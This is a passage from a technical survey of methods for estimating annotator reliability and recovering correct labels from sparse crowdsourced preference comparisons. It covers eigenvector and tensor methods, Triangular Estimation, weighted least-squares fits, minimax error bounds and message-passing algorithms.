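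The correction works only if the overlap graph is well mixed, meaning that the largest eigenvalue of the overlap table is far above the next one (a large eigengap). If the annotators form two clusters with few links between them, the eigengap is small, and the leading eigenvector may describe mostly one cluster. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) also notes this requirement in its survey of alternatives to majority voting.

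Two labels per comparison cause a further problem. For a well-mixed pool in which everyone labels r comparisons and each comparison gets ℓ labels, Dalvi and colleagues prove that the mean squared error in the reliabilities is at most of order 1/ℓ + 1/√r, ignoring logarithmic factors. More labels per annotator shrink only the second term, so at ℓ = 2 the bound never approaches zero. The 1/ℓ term comes from the diagonal of the agreement counts, where each annotator is compared with themselves. Each annotator shares r comparisons with themselves and r(ℓ − 1) with everyone else combined, so at ℓ = 2 half of the shared comparisons carry no information. An estimator that ignores the diagonal avoids this.

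### Three groups and a tensor

Zhang and colleagues wanted an initial estimate of full confusion matrices, which agreement rates alone generally can't determine. Their method uses moments, which are averages of products of labels.

They first split the annotators at random into three groups and average each group's labels on every comparison. Each label is a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and someone who didn't label the comparison contributes only zeros. In a group of 30 where two people choose A and one declares a tie, the average is (2/30, 0, 1/30) for the options A, B and tie. Grouping combines the evidence from people who each labelled little. It also removes the diagonal problem, because each person is in only one group and so their labels are never multiplied by themselves.

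The second moments are the average products of two groups' lists, which show how often each label in one group coincides with each label in the other. The third moments are the average products of all three groups' lists. With three options, they form a 3 × 3 × 3 table, called a tensor. The third moments remove the ambiguity that pairs of labels leave if the columns of each group's confusion matrix are linearly independent.

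The groups differ in accuracy, so the method uses the second moments to convert the lists from two of them to the scale of the third. The moments then take the form

M₂ = Σ w_l μ_l ⊗ μ_l and M₃ = Σ w_l μ_l ⊗ μ_l ⊗ μ_l.

Here w_l is how often label l is correct, μ_l lists how often the group gives each label when l is correct, and ⊗ stands for the table of all products. The aim is to find each μ_l.

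The next step is whitening, a change of coordinates that turns M₂ into the identity matrix. In the new coordinates the unknown vectors are perpendicular to one another, which makes them easy to separate. The tensor power method starts with a random vector, multiplies the tensor by it twice to get a new vector, rescales the result and repeats. Each round squares the vector's components along the perpendicular directions, so the largest soon dominates. If two labels are equally common and the components start at 0.8 and 0.6, the ratio between them grows from about 1.3 to about 100 in four rounds. Once the vector has converged to one direction, the algorithm subtracts that direction from the tensor and repeats the process to find the next. Undoing the whitening gives the columns of the group's confusion matrix.

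The columns come out in no particular order. Zhang and colleagues match each column to the label where its entry is largest, which assumes that within every group the correct label is on average more likely than any particular wrong one. Individual annotators can be malicious as long as the rest of their group outweighs them. To estimate one person's confusion matrix, the method compares that person's labels with the average labels of another group. The method has already estimated that group's confusion matrix, so it only has to solve a set of linear equations. EM then starts from these individual matrices, and with enough data a single round brings the error close to the best possible.

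When labels are sparse, the theorem about the starting point can require a very large number of comparisons, because that number depends on a very high power of the labelling density. If every annotator labels the same share of the comparisons, halving that share multiplies the required number by 2²⁸, or about 270 million. This is only a sufficient condition, and the method does far better in simulations, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for sparse datasets.

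The method fails completely if no comparison has at least three labels. A comparison contributes to the third moments only if all three groups labelled it. With two labels, at least one group's average is a list of zeros, so every product is zero. If no comparison has more than two labels, the whole tensor is zero, however many comparisons there are, and the algorithm has nothing to decompose. Even a comparison with three labels contributes only 2/9 of the time, because the labels must fall into three different groups.

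Zhang and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm for the one-coin model, and it still works on doubly labelled data because it uses only pairs. For each annotator i, it finds the two other annotators, a and b, whose agreement with each other is furthest from 50%. It then estimates

p_i = ½ ± ½√(C_ia C_ib / C_ab).

The sign is positive if i tends to agree with a fixed reference annotator, and negative otherwise. If the average accuracy is below 50%, the algorithm replaces every p_i by 1 − p_i. It then runs EM.

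### Triangles

Bonald and Combes use the same formula, but without EM afterwards. Their method, Triangular Estimation, computes

θ_k² = C_ik C_jk / C_ij

for each annotator k, where i and j are again the pair with the strongest agreement or disagreement. It needs no iteration. A collector can keep two running totals for each pair, the pair overlap and the agreements minus disagreements, and update them whenever a label arrives.

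The method finds the signs from the identity

θ_k × (θ_1 + … + θ_n) = θ_k² + the sum of C_ik over all other annotators i.

The reliabilities sum to more than zero by assumption, so the right-hand side has the same sign as θ_k. Bonald and Combes use this to set the sign for the annotator whose right-hand side is largest in absolute value, because that sign is least likely to be wrong. Every other annotator's sign depends on whether they tend to agree with that annotator. In a sparse dataset, many annotators share no comparisons with the reference annotator, so an analyst would have to pass the signs along chains of annotators who do share comparisons.

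Small overlaps make the triangle formula very unstable. The standard error of C_ij is

√((1 − θ_i² θ_j²)/N_ij).

For two honest annotators with θ = 0.5 and 20 shared comparisons, the true product is 0.25 and the standard error is about 0.22. They agree on 10 or fewer comparisons about 18% of the time, which makes the estimated product zero or negative. When each comparison has two labels, the three sides of a triangle come from separate comparisons, so the chance that at least one side is zero or negative is 44%.

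Even when all three estimates have the right sign, the result depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose Karim agrees with Ines on 13 of 20 comparisons and with Jonas on 12, so the two products are 0.3 and 0.2. If Ines and Jonas agree with each other on 11 of 20, then θ² for Karim is 0.3 × 0.2/0.1 = 0.6, and his estimated accuracy is 89%. If they agree on 15, then with the same labels from Karim, his θ² is 0.12 and his estimated accuracy is 67%.

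Choosing the pair with the strongest agreement makes the estimates worse when overlaps vary. Two annotators who share only one comparison have a C_ij of 1 or −1, the most extreme values possible, so the algorithm tends to select the pairs with the least evidence. If everyone has θ = 0.5 and the algorithm selects such a pair, the denominator is 1 instead of 0.25. Even with perfect values in the numerator, the formula then gives θ = 0.25, half the true value. Bonald and Combes avoid this problem in their analysis by assuming that every annotator answers each question with the same probability, so all pairs overlap about equally. In their tests on real data, they removed anyone with fewer than ten labels. An analyst with sparse data could set a minimum overlap for the pair in the denominator, though that may leave some annotators without a usable triangle.

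### Weighting each pair by its overlap

Ma and colleagues use all the pairs instead of selecting one triangle per annotator. They look for scores x_1, …, x_n that minimise

the sum of N_ij (C_ij − x_i x_j)² over all pairs that overlap.

Each pair is weighted by N_ij because the variance of C_ij is roughly proportional to 1/N_ij, and a least-squares fit should weight each measurement by the inverse of its variance. A pair with 20 shared comparisons therefore counts twenty times as much as a pair with one. The sum leaves out diagonal terms and pairs with no shared comparisons, rather than filling in zeros for those pairs, which avoids two of the problems with eigenvector methods.

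If the other scores are held fixed, the best score for annotator i is

x_i = Σ N_ij x_j C_ij / Σ N_ij x_j²,

where both sums run over i's partners. This is the slope of a weighted regression line through the origin. Partners with scores near zero have little influence, so suspected spammers hardly affect anyone else's score. A single noisy product can't blow up the result either, unless the annotator has only one or two partners. In a pool of just three annotators, the fit normally gives the same answer as the triangle formula and is equally unstable.

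Ma and colleagues minimise the sum by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the scores slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Weighted rank-one problems are computationally intractable in general. But they prove that gradient descent from positive starting scores finds the sizes of all the reliabilities if the products are exact and the graph is connected and has an odd cycle.

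That proof replaces every C_ij with its absolute value and restores the signs afterwards. This is harmless when the products are exact. But with 20 shared comparisons, a spammer's C_ij with anyone has an average absolute value of about 0.18, although its true value is zero. That is close to the 0.25 expected between two honest annotators, so fitting the signed values is safer when overlaps are small.

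In their experiments, they also keep every score at least 1/√N_i away from −1 and 1, where N_i is the amount of data on annotator i. With N_i = 100, no score can exceed 0.9. EM needs the same precaution because triangles and fits can produce scores of 1 or more, and EM never lowers an accuracy estimate that starts at exactly 100%. Zhang and colleagues set a small minimum for every entry of the confusion matrices for a similar reason.

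Ma and colleagues tested the weights on 300 simulated comparisons, running the fit with overlapping pairs weighted equally, by N_ij and by N_ij². When spammers did most of the labelling, these versions mislabelled 33%, 33% and 55% of comparisons, respectively. When skilled annotators did most of it, they mislabelled 17%, 9% and 9%. Weighting by N_ij was best or tied for best both times.

Ma and colleagues also tried rings, in which every annotator has two partners, and stars, in which everyone overlaps with one central person and a single added triangle supplies the odd cycle. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm did almost as well as the weighted fit when all 11 annotators overlapped, but much worse on a ring, which Ma and colleagues attributed to its need for three labels per comparison. In a test on stars, each product contained a random error of up to 0.2. As the pool grew from 21 to 91 annotators,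 the weighted fit's labelling error rose from 4.3% to 6.2%. The error of a vote weighted by the true reliabilities rose from 4.3% to 5.7%, so the larger pool accounted for most of the increase.

### Does a better start give a better finish?

In Zhang and colleagues' main simulation, the choice of starting point for EM made almost no difference to the final labels. They simulated 100 annotators whose accuracies ranged from 30% to 90%, and each annotator labelled a random 20% of 1,000 items. After ten rounds, EM mislabelled 7.64% of items with the spectral start and 7.65% with a majority-vote start, though it converged in fewer rounds with the spectral start. Majority voting alone mislabelled 18.85%. The eigenvector methods of Ghosh and colleagues and of Dalvi and colleagues, which don't use EM, mislabelled 12.35% and 10.49%.

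But a density of 20% gave each item about 20 labels, and any two annotators shared about 40 items. Under those conditions, majority voting starts EM reasonably close to the truth. With two labels per item, the same pool would have a density of 2%, and two annotators would share 0.4 items on average. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence about preference data.

Bonald and Combes found larger differences in pools of 50 annotators who each labelled a quarter of the comparisons. The table shows the largest error in any annotator's θ, averaged over 1,000 runs, for EM started from a spectral estimate and for Triangular Estimation.

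| Pool | Comparisons | EM, one round | EM, ten rounds | Triangles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 with θ = 0.3, 25 spammers | 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.041 | 0.134 |
| One with θ = 1, two with θ = 0.55, 47 spammers | 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.050 |
| Two with θ = 0.9, two with θ = −0.9, 46 with θ ≈ 0.15 | 10,000 | 0.437 | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| Two with θ = 0.9, two with θ = −0.9, 46 with θ ≈ 0.02 | 10,000 | 0.533 | 0.389 | 0.061 |

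Signs are hardest to determine in the last pool. It has two excellent annotators and two equally skilled saboteurs, and the only evidence of which pair is honest comes from the other 46 annotators, whose labels are very slightly better than chance. After ten rounds, EM still had an average error of 0.389, while triangles had an average error of 0.061. Mistaking the saboteurs for the honest pair produces an error of 1.8, so triangles can have made that mistake in at most about 3% of runs.

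Bonald and Combes attribute EM's failure to its spectral start. If that start split the annotators into three random groups, the split is a likely cause. In about four splits out of five, at least one group gets more saboteurs than excellent annotators, and the near-guessers are too weak to make up the difference. This violates the assumption that each group is right on average. Triangular Estimation sets the overall sign of its reliability estimates once, using the whole pool.

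Triangles did worst in the first pool, where pairs shared only about 60 comparisons on average instead of about 600. Their error was three times that of ten rounds of EM, which Bonald and Combes attribute to the small number of comparisons. Because triangles are better at signs and EM is better at reducing noise, Bonald and Combes suggest starting EM from the triangle estimates. For sparse preference data, it seems better to estimate sizes with the weighted fit than with triangles, then decide signs using the whole connected pool, and then run EM.

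### Recent variants

*Vector Prism* (2025), a method for animating vector graphics, uses the same rank-one structure. It treats several ways of rendering an image as the annotators and takes their reliabilities from the leading eigenvector of a table of agreement rates. With m cases and n annotators, its error bound is a constant times √(n/m) + ε, where every agreement rate must be accurate to within ε. This suits a small panel that judges every case. In a sparse pool, an agreement rate based on 20 shared comparisons has a standard error of 0.11. Among thousands of pairs, the worst rates will be much further off, and most pairs may have no agreement rate.

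A more relevant change is to link annotators through the responses they judge, so that they don't have to label the same comparisons. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each response w a reward r_w and each annotator s a competence β_s between −1 and 1. The probability that the annotator prefers response w to response l is

σ(β_s (r_w − r_l)),

where σ is the logistic function from the reward model's loss. A competence of 0 describes a spammer and −1 an adversary. Unlike in the one-coin model, annotators with positive competence make fewer mistakes when the two responses differ more in quality.

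If one person compares responses 1 and 2 and another compares responses 2 and 3, both labels provide evidence about response 2. With enough such links, annotators who never share a comparison can help calibrate each other. The products β_s r_w again form a rank-one table, now with annotators as rows and responses as columns, and each M-step fits that table to the data. Shejole and colleagues prove that, when annotators and responses are paired at random and there are enough labels, every local minimum of this fit is nearly as good as the best one.

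That result covers a single M-step. The full EM run is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point of the likelihood, so its starting point can still matter. As in the one-coin model, the analyst also has to assume which side is honest. The links exist only if the same response appears in more than one comparison. When a developer generates two new responses for every prompt and uses them once, each reward appears in a single comparison, and the annotators are again connected only by the comparisons they both labelled.

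## What is the smallest error that any method can guarantee?

Poor reliability estimates may be due to the method or the data. Triangular Estimation beat EM on some simulated pools and lost to it on others, so simulations alone can't show how much a better algorithm would help. The minimax error can help answer this. It is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve over a class of problems, such as all pools with at least three informative annotators. If the minimax error has a lower bound, no method can guarantee an error below that bound across the whole class.

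The definition uses the worst case because almost any estimator does well for some pool of annotators. For example, an estimator that ignores the data and rates every annotator 75% accurate makes no error when all of them are 75% accurate.

### Telling two pools apart

The usual proof of a lower bound compares two possible pools of annotators. Suppose some annotator's reliability differs between them by at least 2ε, but the two pools produce nearly the same data. An estimator that always came within ε of the truth would reveal which pool the data came from. Because no test can reliably distinguish the pools, every estimator must sometimes be off by at least ε in one of them.

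The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, measures how different the data are. It is the average, per comparison, of the logarithm of the ratio between the data's probabilities in the two pools. Bonald and Combes use a standard result: after m comparisons, in at least one of the pools, the estimator will be wrong by ε or more with probability at least

¼ e^(−mD).

If D is zero, this probability never falls below a quarter, however large m is. This happened with Ava, Ben and Cleo, whose chain of overlaps fitted many different reliabilities equally well.

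For example, suppose a collector grades an annotator against an answer key, and the annotator's accuracy is either 75% or 70%. D is about 0.0062 per label. For one of the two accuracies, any method's estimate after 100 labels must be off by 2.5 percentage points or more at least 13% of the time. This limit is weak, since estimating a 75% annotator's accuracy by counting right answers gives an error that large about 56% of the time.

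Suppose the collector has no answer key and instead compares the same annotator with a colleague known to be right 75% of the time. The two accuracies then produce agreement rates of 62.5% and 60%, and D falls to about 0.0013. The collector would need 470 shared comparisons to get as much evidence as from 100 graded labels.

### The limit that remains with an answer key

Zhang and colleagues apply the two-point argument to one column of a confusion matrix, which lists how often annotator i reports each label when label l is correct. They prove that the expected squared error of any estimator, in the worst case, is at least a constant times

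1/(π_i w_l m),

unless there are so few labels that the bound stops at a fixed value. Here π_i is the share of comparisons that annotator i labels and w_l is how often l is correct. The denominator is therefore the expected number of labels that the annotator gave in that class. Halving the typical error takes four times as many labels from that person.

The proof considers two possible annotators, one who guesses between two labels and one who slightly favours one of them. It assumes the collector already knows every correct label, so neither a better algorithm nor more annotators can remove this error.

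The constant is again too small for planning. With 100 labels in a class, the proven lower bound on the typical error is only 0.7 percentage points, but grading a random guesser on 100 labels gives a typical error of 5 points.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that EM, given a good starting estimate, comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. But they assume enough labels per comparison to recover every correct label, so EM is effectively scoring annotators against known answers. For 1,000 comparisons and annotators who are right 75% of the time, the constants in their proof would require about 940 labels per comparison. The number actually needed is surely far lower, but it is more than two, because when two equally good annotators disagree, their labels don't show which answer is correct.

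### The limit without an answer key

Bonald and Combes prove a stricter bound for the one-coin model. It uses five quantities:

- α is the probability that an annotator labels any given comparison.
- a measures how informative the annotators are. If we leave out any one annotator, some pair among the rest must have reliabilities whose product is at least a² in size. Three annotators with |θ| of at least a are enough.
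- b is a lower limit on the sum of all the reliabilities.
- ε is the error that the collector wants to stay below for every annotator's θ.
- δ is the probability of missing that target for at least one annotator.

The theorem covers values of a and b between 0 and 1, δ below ¼, and ε below a, (1 − a)/2 and ¼. Every estimator misses the target with probability at least δ, for some pool in the class, if m is no larger than the greater of

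size term: (1/512) × (1 − a)/(α² a⁴ ε²) × ln(1/(4δ))

sign term: (1/1024) × (1 − a)⁴ (n − 4)/(α² a² b²) × ln(1/(4δ)).

The size term comes from a pool with one perfect annotator, two weaker ones with θ = a, and spammers. In the alternative pool, the best annotator has θ = 1 − 2ε and the two weaker ones have θ = a/(1 − 2ε). The best annotator's products with the others are the same in both pools, so the only difference is how often the two weaker annotators agree with each other. With ε = 0.1, the agreement rates are:

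| θ of the weaker annotators (a) | Best annotator with either weaker one | Weaker pair, if the best has θ = 1 | Weaker pair, if the best has θ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 75% | 62.5% | 69.5% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 53.1% | 54.9% |

If a is halved, the gap between the last two columns shrinks from 7 points to 1.8. Detecting a gap one quarter the size takes about 16 times as many shared comparisons, which is where the a⁴ comes from. Halving ε roughly halves the gap, so detecting it takes about four times as many comparisons.

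Each annotator labels a given comparison with probability α, so the expected pair overlap is α²m. If we ignore the factor 1 − a, the size term implies that the required pair overlap grows as 1/(a⁴ε²). Spreading the same number of labels over twice as many annotators halves α and reduces each pair's expected overlap to a quarter.

The limit from Zhang and colleagues depends on α only through the number of labels each person gives. In a pool of 100 annotators with about two labels per comparison, α is 2%. With a = 0.5 and constants ignored, Bonald and Combes's limit on the error is then about 28 times as high as Zhang and colleagues' limit. But Bonald and Combes's hard pool is unusual because only one pair of annotators provides the decisive evidence. In an ordinary pool, an annotator has many informative partners whose evidence adds up.

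### The hard case for signs

The sign term comes from a pool of two good annotators (θ = a), two saboteurs (θ = −a) and n − 4 near-guessers whose reliabilities add up to b. EM did worst on this kind of pool in Bonald and Combes's simulations. The alternative pool swaps the reliabilities of the good annotators and the saboteurs, which changes only how often these four agree with the near-guessers.

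With a = 0.5 and 50 near-guessers who are each right 50.5% of the time, so that b = 0.5, a good annotator agrees with each near-guesser on 50.25% of comparisons and a saboteur agrees on 49.75%. Even if the collector knew that the true pool was one of these two, identifying the true pool correctly 95% of the time would take about 540 shared comparisons for each of the 200 relevant pairs. If the 50 were ordinary honest annotators with θ = 0.5, about 40 shared comparisons in total would be enough.

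The target error ε doesn't appear in the sign term because choosing the wrong sign gives an error of 2a, however precise the size estimates are. Bonald and Combes suggest that signs become easy to determine once b is well above √n. A pool of 100 honest annotators with θ = 0.5 has b = 50, while √n = 10, so the sign term matters mainly when honest and malicious annotators nearly balance each other.

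### How close Triangular Estimation comes

Bonald and Combes also prove an upper bound for Triangular Estimation, their method of computing each reliability from agreements within a group of three. It comes within ε of every reliability, with probability at least 1 − δ, once m exceeds both

69,120/(α² a⁴ ε²) × ln(6n²/δ) and 1,920 n/(α² a² b²) × ln(4n²/δ).

The powers of α, a, b and ε match those in the lower bound, so no method can scale better in these quantities in the worst case. The remaining gap includes a logarithm of n, because the proof of the upper bound must control the errors of all pairs at once, while the lower bound compares only two pools. Going from 100 annotators to 10,000 raises the first requirement by about two thirds. The bounds also differ for excellent annotators, since the lower bound shrinks to zero as a approaches 1 and the upper bound doesn't.

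But these formulas don't give usable counts. With a = 0.5, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 100 annotators, the size term rules out success only when the expected pair overlap is below about 2.5, and the upper bound guarantees success only when it reaches about 1.5 billion. By direct calculation for the pools in the table, telling a best annotator with θ = 1 from one with θ = 0.8, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 490 comparisons labelled by both weaker annotators if a = 0.5, and about 8,700 if a = 0.25. Even these figures assume that the collector has already narrowed the possibilities to two.

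The theorems are better suited to comparing designs. If easier prompts raised honest accuracy from 75% to 87.5%, a would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and the a⁴ factor alone would cut the required overlap by about 80%.

### How the overlap graph changes the error

In Bonald and Combes's model, all pairs of annotators overlap about equally. Ma and colleagues give an error bound for any connected overlap graph with an odd cycle, provided all reliabilities are positive and the errors in the agreement rates are small enough. It covers a variant of their weighted fit. If every linked pair shares N comparisons, the square root of the summed squared errors in θ is at most

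(K/κ²) × √n × (d/λ) × (1/√N),

times a logarithmic factor. K and κ are upper and lower limits on the reliabilities, and d is the largest number of partners that anyone has. λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a table with a 1 for each linked pair and each person's number of partners on the diagonal. (This table is called the signless Laplacian, and λ is the eigenvalue that reaches zero when a graph has no odd cycle.)

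The ratio d/λ contains the effect of the graph's shape. For 11 annotators, it is:

| Overlap graph | Links | d | λ | d/λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every pair linked | 55 | 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| Ring | 11 | 2 | 0.081 | 25 |
| Star with one extra link | 11 | 10 | 0.128 | 78 |

For a ring of 101 annotators, the ratio is about 2,100, while linking every pair keeps it near 1.

This guarantee applies to one algorithm and does not limit what others can achieve. It is probably also very pessimistic, because the proof allows the errors in the agreement rates to have the worst possible pattern, whereas independent sampling errors partly cancel. On a ring, the reliabilities follow directly from the products, so we can calculate their standard errors. If every annotator has θ = 0.5 and each pair of neighbours shares 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of θ is about 0.05 for a triangle, 0.10 for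 a ring of 11 and 0.3 for a ring of 101. The error grows only with the square root of the ring's length.

The factor κ² also makes the bound depend on the weakest annotator. Lowering κ from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies the bound by 100, even if only one person is that weak. Ma and colleagues suggest dropping annotators who are close to guessing, since their votes would get almost no weight anyway. That makes sense for recovering labels, but a collector who wants to identify spammers still has to estimate those annotators' reliability.

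### Labels can be accurate when the scores are not

The limits for recovering correct labels are quite different. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, study pools in which everyone labels every comparison, so ℓ = n. Let q be the pool's collective quality, the average of θ_i². They prove that when q is below ½, any method's worst-case share of mislabelled comparisons is at least a constant times e^(−6ℓq). Under further conditions, a version of EM achieves e^(−ℓq/2) or better. Both rates fall exponentially with the number of labels per comparison, and neither contains m.

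*Recovering Top-Two Answers and Confusion Probability in Multi-Choice Crowdsourcing* (2023) gives a simple argument for why the smallest possible error falls exponentially with the number of labels per comparison, ℓ. Suppose a share q of the annotators is perfect and the rest are spammers. If only spammers label a comparison, even someone who knows who the spammers are must guess the answer. With two options and random assignment, the error is therefore at least ½(1 − q)^ℓ. For q = 0.25, that is 28% with two labels, 12% with five and 2.8% with ten.

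*Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (Gao, Lu and Zhou, 2016) gives the exact rate at which the best possible error falls as labels accumulate, when reliabilities are known. The error shrinks roughly like the product of √(1 − θ_i²) over the annotators who labelled the comparison. An annotator with θ = 0.5 contributes a factor of 0.87, as does a known inverter with θ = −0.5. A spammer contributes a factor of 1. By this formula, reaching an error of 1% takes 32 labels from annotators with θ = 0.5, but direct calculation shows that 19 are enough.

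They also prove that estimated reliabilities can achieve the same rate. It is enough for the errors in the estimates, measured on a logarithmic scale and summed over annotators, to be small compared with the pool's total information. One person's score can therefore be badly wrong without raising the error rate much. Suppose a pool has 99 honest annotators who are right 75% of the time and one inverter, and each comparison gets five labels from randomly chosen people. If the collector knows who the inverter is, the best vote mislabels 10.4% of comparisons. Treating the inverter as honest raises this to 10.9%.

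Bonald and Combes's simulations show the same pattern. In the pool with 25 annotators at θ = 0.3 and 25 spammers, Triangular Estimation had three times the error of ten rounds of EM in estimating reliability, but it mislabelled 25.0% of comparisons, compared with 22.8% for EM. A vote weighted by the true reliabilities mislabelled 22.7%.

Reliability estimates improve much more slowly than inferred labels. Under the same conditions as their result for EM, Gao and Zhou prove that, with high probability, all annotators' estimated accuracies are within 2√(ln m/m) of the truth, where m is the number of comparisons. That is 6 percentage points when every annotator has labelled the same 10,000 comparisons. They also show that, for a few annotators at a time, the errors approach those of grading against an answer key.

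When each comparison has two labels, a collector with a huge dataset can estimate every annotator's reliability almost perfectly and still recover many labels incorrectly. The best way to combine two votes is to follow the more reliable annotator, so the result is never more accurate than that person alone. If every annotator is right 75% of the time, a quarter of the recovered labels will be wrong.

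### Changing the class

Every minimax result depends on the class of problems it covers. A lower bound for the one-coin model also applies to any broader class that contains it, because adding problems can't reduce the worst-case error, but an upper bound for the one-coin model may not apply to the broader class.

Gao and Zhou give an example with two types of comparison. Half the annotators are right 80% of the time on the first type and guess on the second, and the other half do the reverse. If only about √m of the m comparisons are of the second type, EM gives more weight to the wrong annotators on those comparisons. With probability at least 30%, it mislabels at least √m/8 comparisons, and hiring more annotators doesn't remove this error, whereas the error of majority voting falls exponentially with the number of annotators. The same problem could arise with preference data if most prompts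 were for code and a few were for poetry. *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types* (2023) extends the one-coin model to two types of task and uses Triangular Estimation as part of its theory.

Assuming more about the annotators can reduce the error. In *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing*, Imamura, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) assume that annotators fall into a limited number of types, each with its own confusion matrix. They simulated 100 annotators and 1,000 items. When each annotator gave only two or ten labels, Dawid and Skene's model recovered the correct labels hardly better than chance, but the model with types stayed accurate. But two labels per annotator made only 200 labels for 1,000 items, and few items could have had more than one. The correct labels were also split 70 to 30, which makes even single labels informative. Shuffled preference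 data don't have this uneven split, so assuming types would probably help less.

A collector who knows roughly how reliability varies among annotators can also bound the average error instead of the worst-case error. *Ranking a Set of Objects using Heterogeneous Workers* (2023) does this for workers who compare pairs of objects. It assumes that the distributions of worker reliability and object quality are known, and derives a lower limit on the mean squared error of any estimator. Pools like those behind the size and sign terms have little effect on such a limit if they are rare, but the limit is only as trustworthy as the assumed distributions.

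## When can small overlaps be pooled across a large group of annotators?

Suppose 100 annotators label 10,000 comparisons, with random assignment and two labels per comparison. Each annotator gives 200 labels. There are 4,950 pairs of annotators, so any two share only about two comparisons. The standard error of C_ij is then about 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is too large for any single pair to be informative. But each of an annotator's 200 comparisons also has a label from someone else, so the annotator's total overlap is 200. Evidence accumulates across all 99 partners, unlike in the pools behind the worst-case bounds.

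### If the partners' reliabilities were known

Suppose the collector knows every reliability except that of annotator i. Score each overlap +1 if the two labels agree and −1 if they don't. With partner j, the score has mean θ_i θ_j and variance 1 − θ_i² θ_j². The weighted fit of Ma and colleagues then gives the pooled estimate

θ_i ≈ Σ N_ij C_ij θ_j / Σ N_ij θ_j².

If all the partners have the same reliability θ, this is just annotator i's average score divided by θ. With two labels per comparison, every overlap comes from a different comparison, so the scores are independent and their average has variance (1 − θ_i² θ²)/N_i. Dividing the average by θ divides its variance by θ²:

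variance of the estimate = (1 − θ_i² θ²)/(N_i θ²).

For an honest annotator in the running example, θ_i = θ = 0.5 and N_i = 200, so the standard error is about 0.14, or 7 percentage points of accuracy. With an answer key for the same 200 comparisons, it would be 0.06, or 3 percentage points. In this example, 200 overlaps with colleagues who are right 75% of the time therefore give about as much information as 40 graded labels.

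Spreading an annotator's 200 overlaps across 99 partners instead of two makes no difference if the partners' reliabilities are known, but it is safer if they aren't. One spammer makes the triangle calculation fail when there are only two partners, but wastes about 1% of the evidence when there are 99.

If partners differ in θ, the variance is roughly 1/(N_i q), where the collective quality q is the average of θ² over the pool. A partner with θ = 0.8 contributes about two and a half times as much information per overlap as one with θ = 0.5.

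When comparisons have more than two labels each, total overlap overstates the evidence. An annotator who labels 50 comparisons that each have five labels in total also has 200 overlaps, but one mistake can cause four disagreements. The standard error is 0.17 instead of 0.14, and adding more annotators to those 50 comparisons can't reduce it below 0.12, the standard error with an answer key.

### If only the average is known

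The collector doesn't know the partners' reliabilities, but in a mostly honest pool their average may be enough to estimate annotator i's reliability, θ_i. Under random assignment, annotator i's average score is about θ_i μ, where μ is the mean reliability of the pool. The average score over all 10,000 comparisons is about μ², so its square root gives μ to within about 0.01 in the example. We take the positive root because we assume the pool is honest on balance. Dividing annotator i's average score by this estimate instead of the true μ hardly changes the standard error of 0.14.

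This shortcut ignores differences between partners, so a spammer's agreement counts as much as an expert's. Suppose half the annotators have θ = 0.7 and the other half are spammers. The standard error for a spammer's score is then 0.20 with the shortcut and 0.14 with the correct weights, so the shortcut needs twice as much overlap for the same precision.

The shortcut fails completely when honest and malicious annotators balance each other. If half the pool has θ = 0.5 and half has θ = −0.5, then μ is zero and everyone agrees with the rest of the pool about half the time. The collector would have to work out which group each annotator belongs to by using pairs of annotators that share about two comparisons each.

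### Passing evidence around the graph

Karger, Oh and Shah (2013), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, give an algorithm that learns the labels and the weights together. Let L_si be annotator i's label on comparison s, coded +1 for A and −1 for B. The algorithm repeats two updates:

x_(s→i) = Σ L_sj y_(j→s), over the other annotators j who labelled comparison s

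y_(i→s) = Σ L_ti x_(t→i), over the other comparisons t that annotator i labelled.

The number x_(s→i) is the current evidence that A is better on comparison s, excluding annotator i's label. The number y_(i→s) is annotator i's current reliability score, excluding comparison s. Such algorithms are called message passing because they send each number along a link between a comparison and an annotator.

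The scores start as random numbers with an average of 1, so the algorithm initially treats people as generally reliable. After some rounds, it labels each comparison with a vote weighted by each person's score.

With two labels per comparison, the updates make an annotator's new score the sum of their partners' scores, with a plus sign for each agreement and a minus sign for each disagreement. This is the eigenvector calculation described earlier, except that the message an annotator sends through a comparison leaves out what they received through that same comparison. Otherwise, if Ava agreed with Ben, her score would raise his, and his higher score would then raise hers through the same agreement.

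### Signal against noise

Whether repeating the updates helps depends on how fast the evidence grows compared with the noise. When an annotator has labelled both comparison t and comparison s, the algorithm uses the label on t to judge the annotator and the label on s to pass the evidence from t to s. Each label points towards the truth with average strength θ, so the evidence is multiplied by θ². The average of θ² over the pool is q.

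In each round, a message collects evidence from (ℓ − 1)(r − 1) such paths, so the signal grows by a factor of (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q. Random errors don't shrink on the way, because the labels are all +1 or −1, but errors from different paths partly cancel. Their typical size therefore grows by only √((ℓ − 1)(r − 1)). The signal outgrows the noise if

(ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1.

In the example with 100 annotators, q is 0.25, so each round increases the signal about 50-fold and the noise about 14-fold. If each annotator gave only 10 labels, the signal would grow 2.25-fold and the noise 3-fold, so each round would make the scores worse.

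(The full calculation by Karger and colleagues includes a further source of noise that grows along with the signal. Above the threshold, the ratio of signal to noise therefore levels off instead of improving forever.)

With q = 0.25, (ℓ − 1)(r − 1) must exceed 16, where ℓ is the number of labels per comparison and r is the number of labels per annotator. One label per comparison is not enough, because the product is then zero however many labels each annotator gives. With two labels per comparison, each annotator needs to give at least 18.

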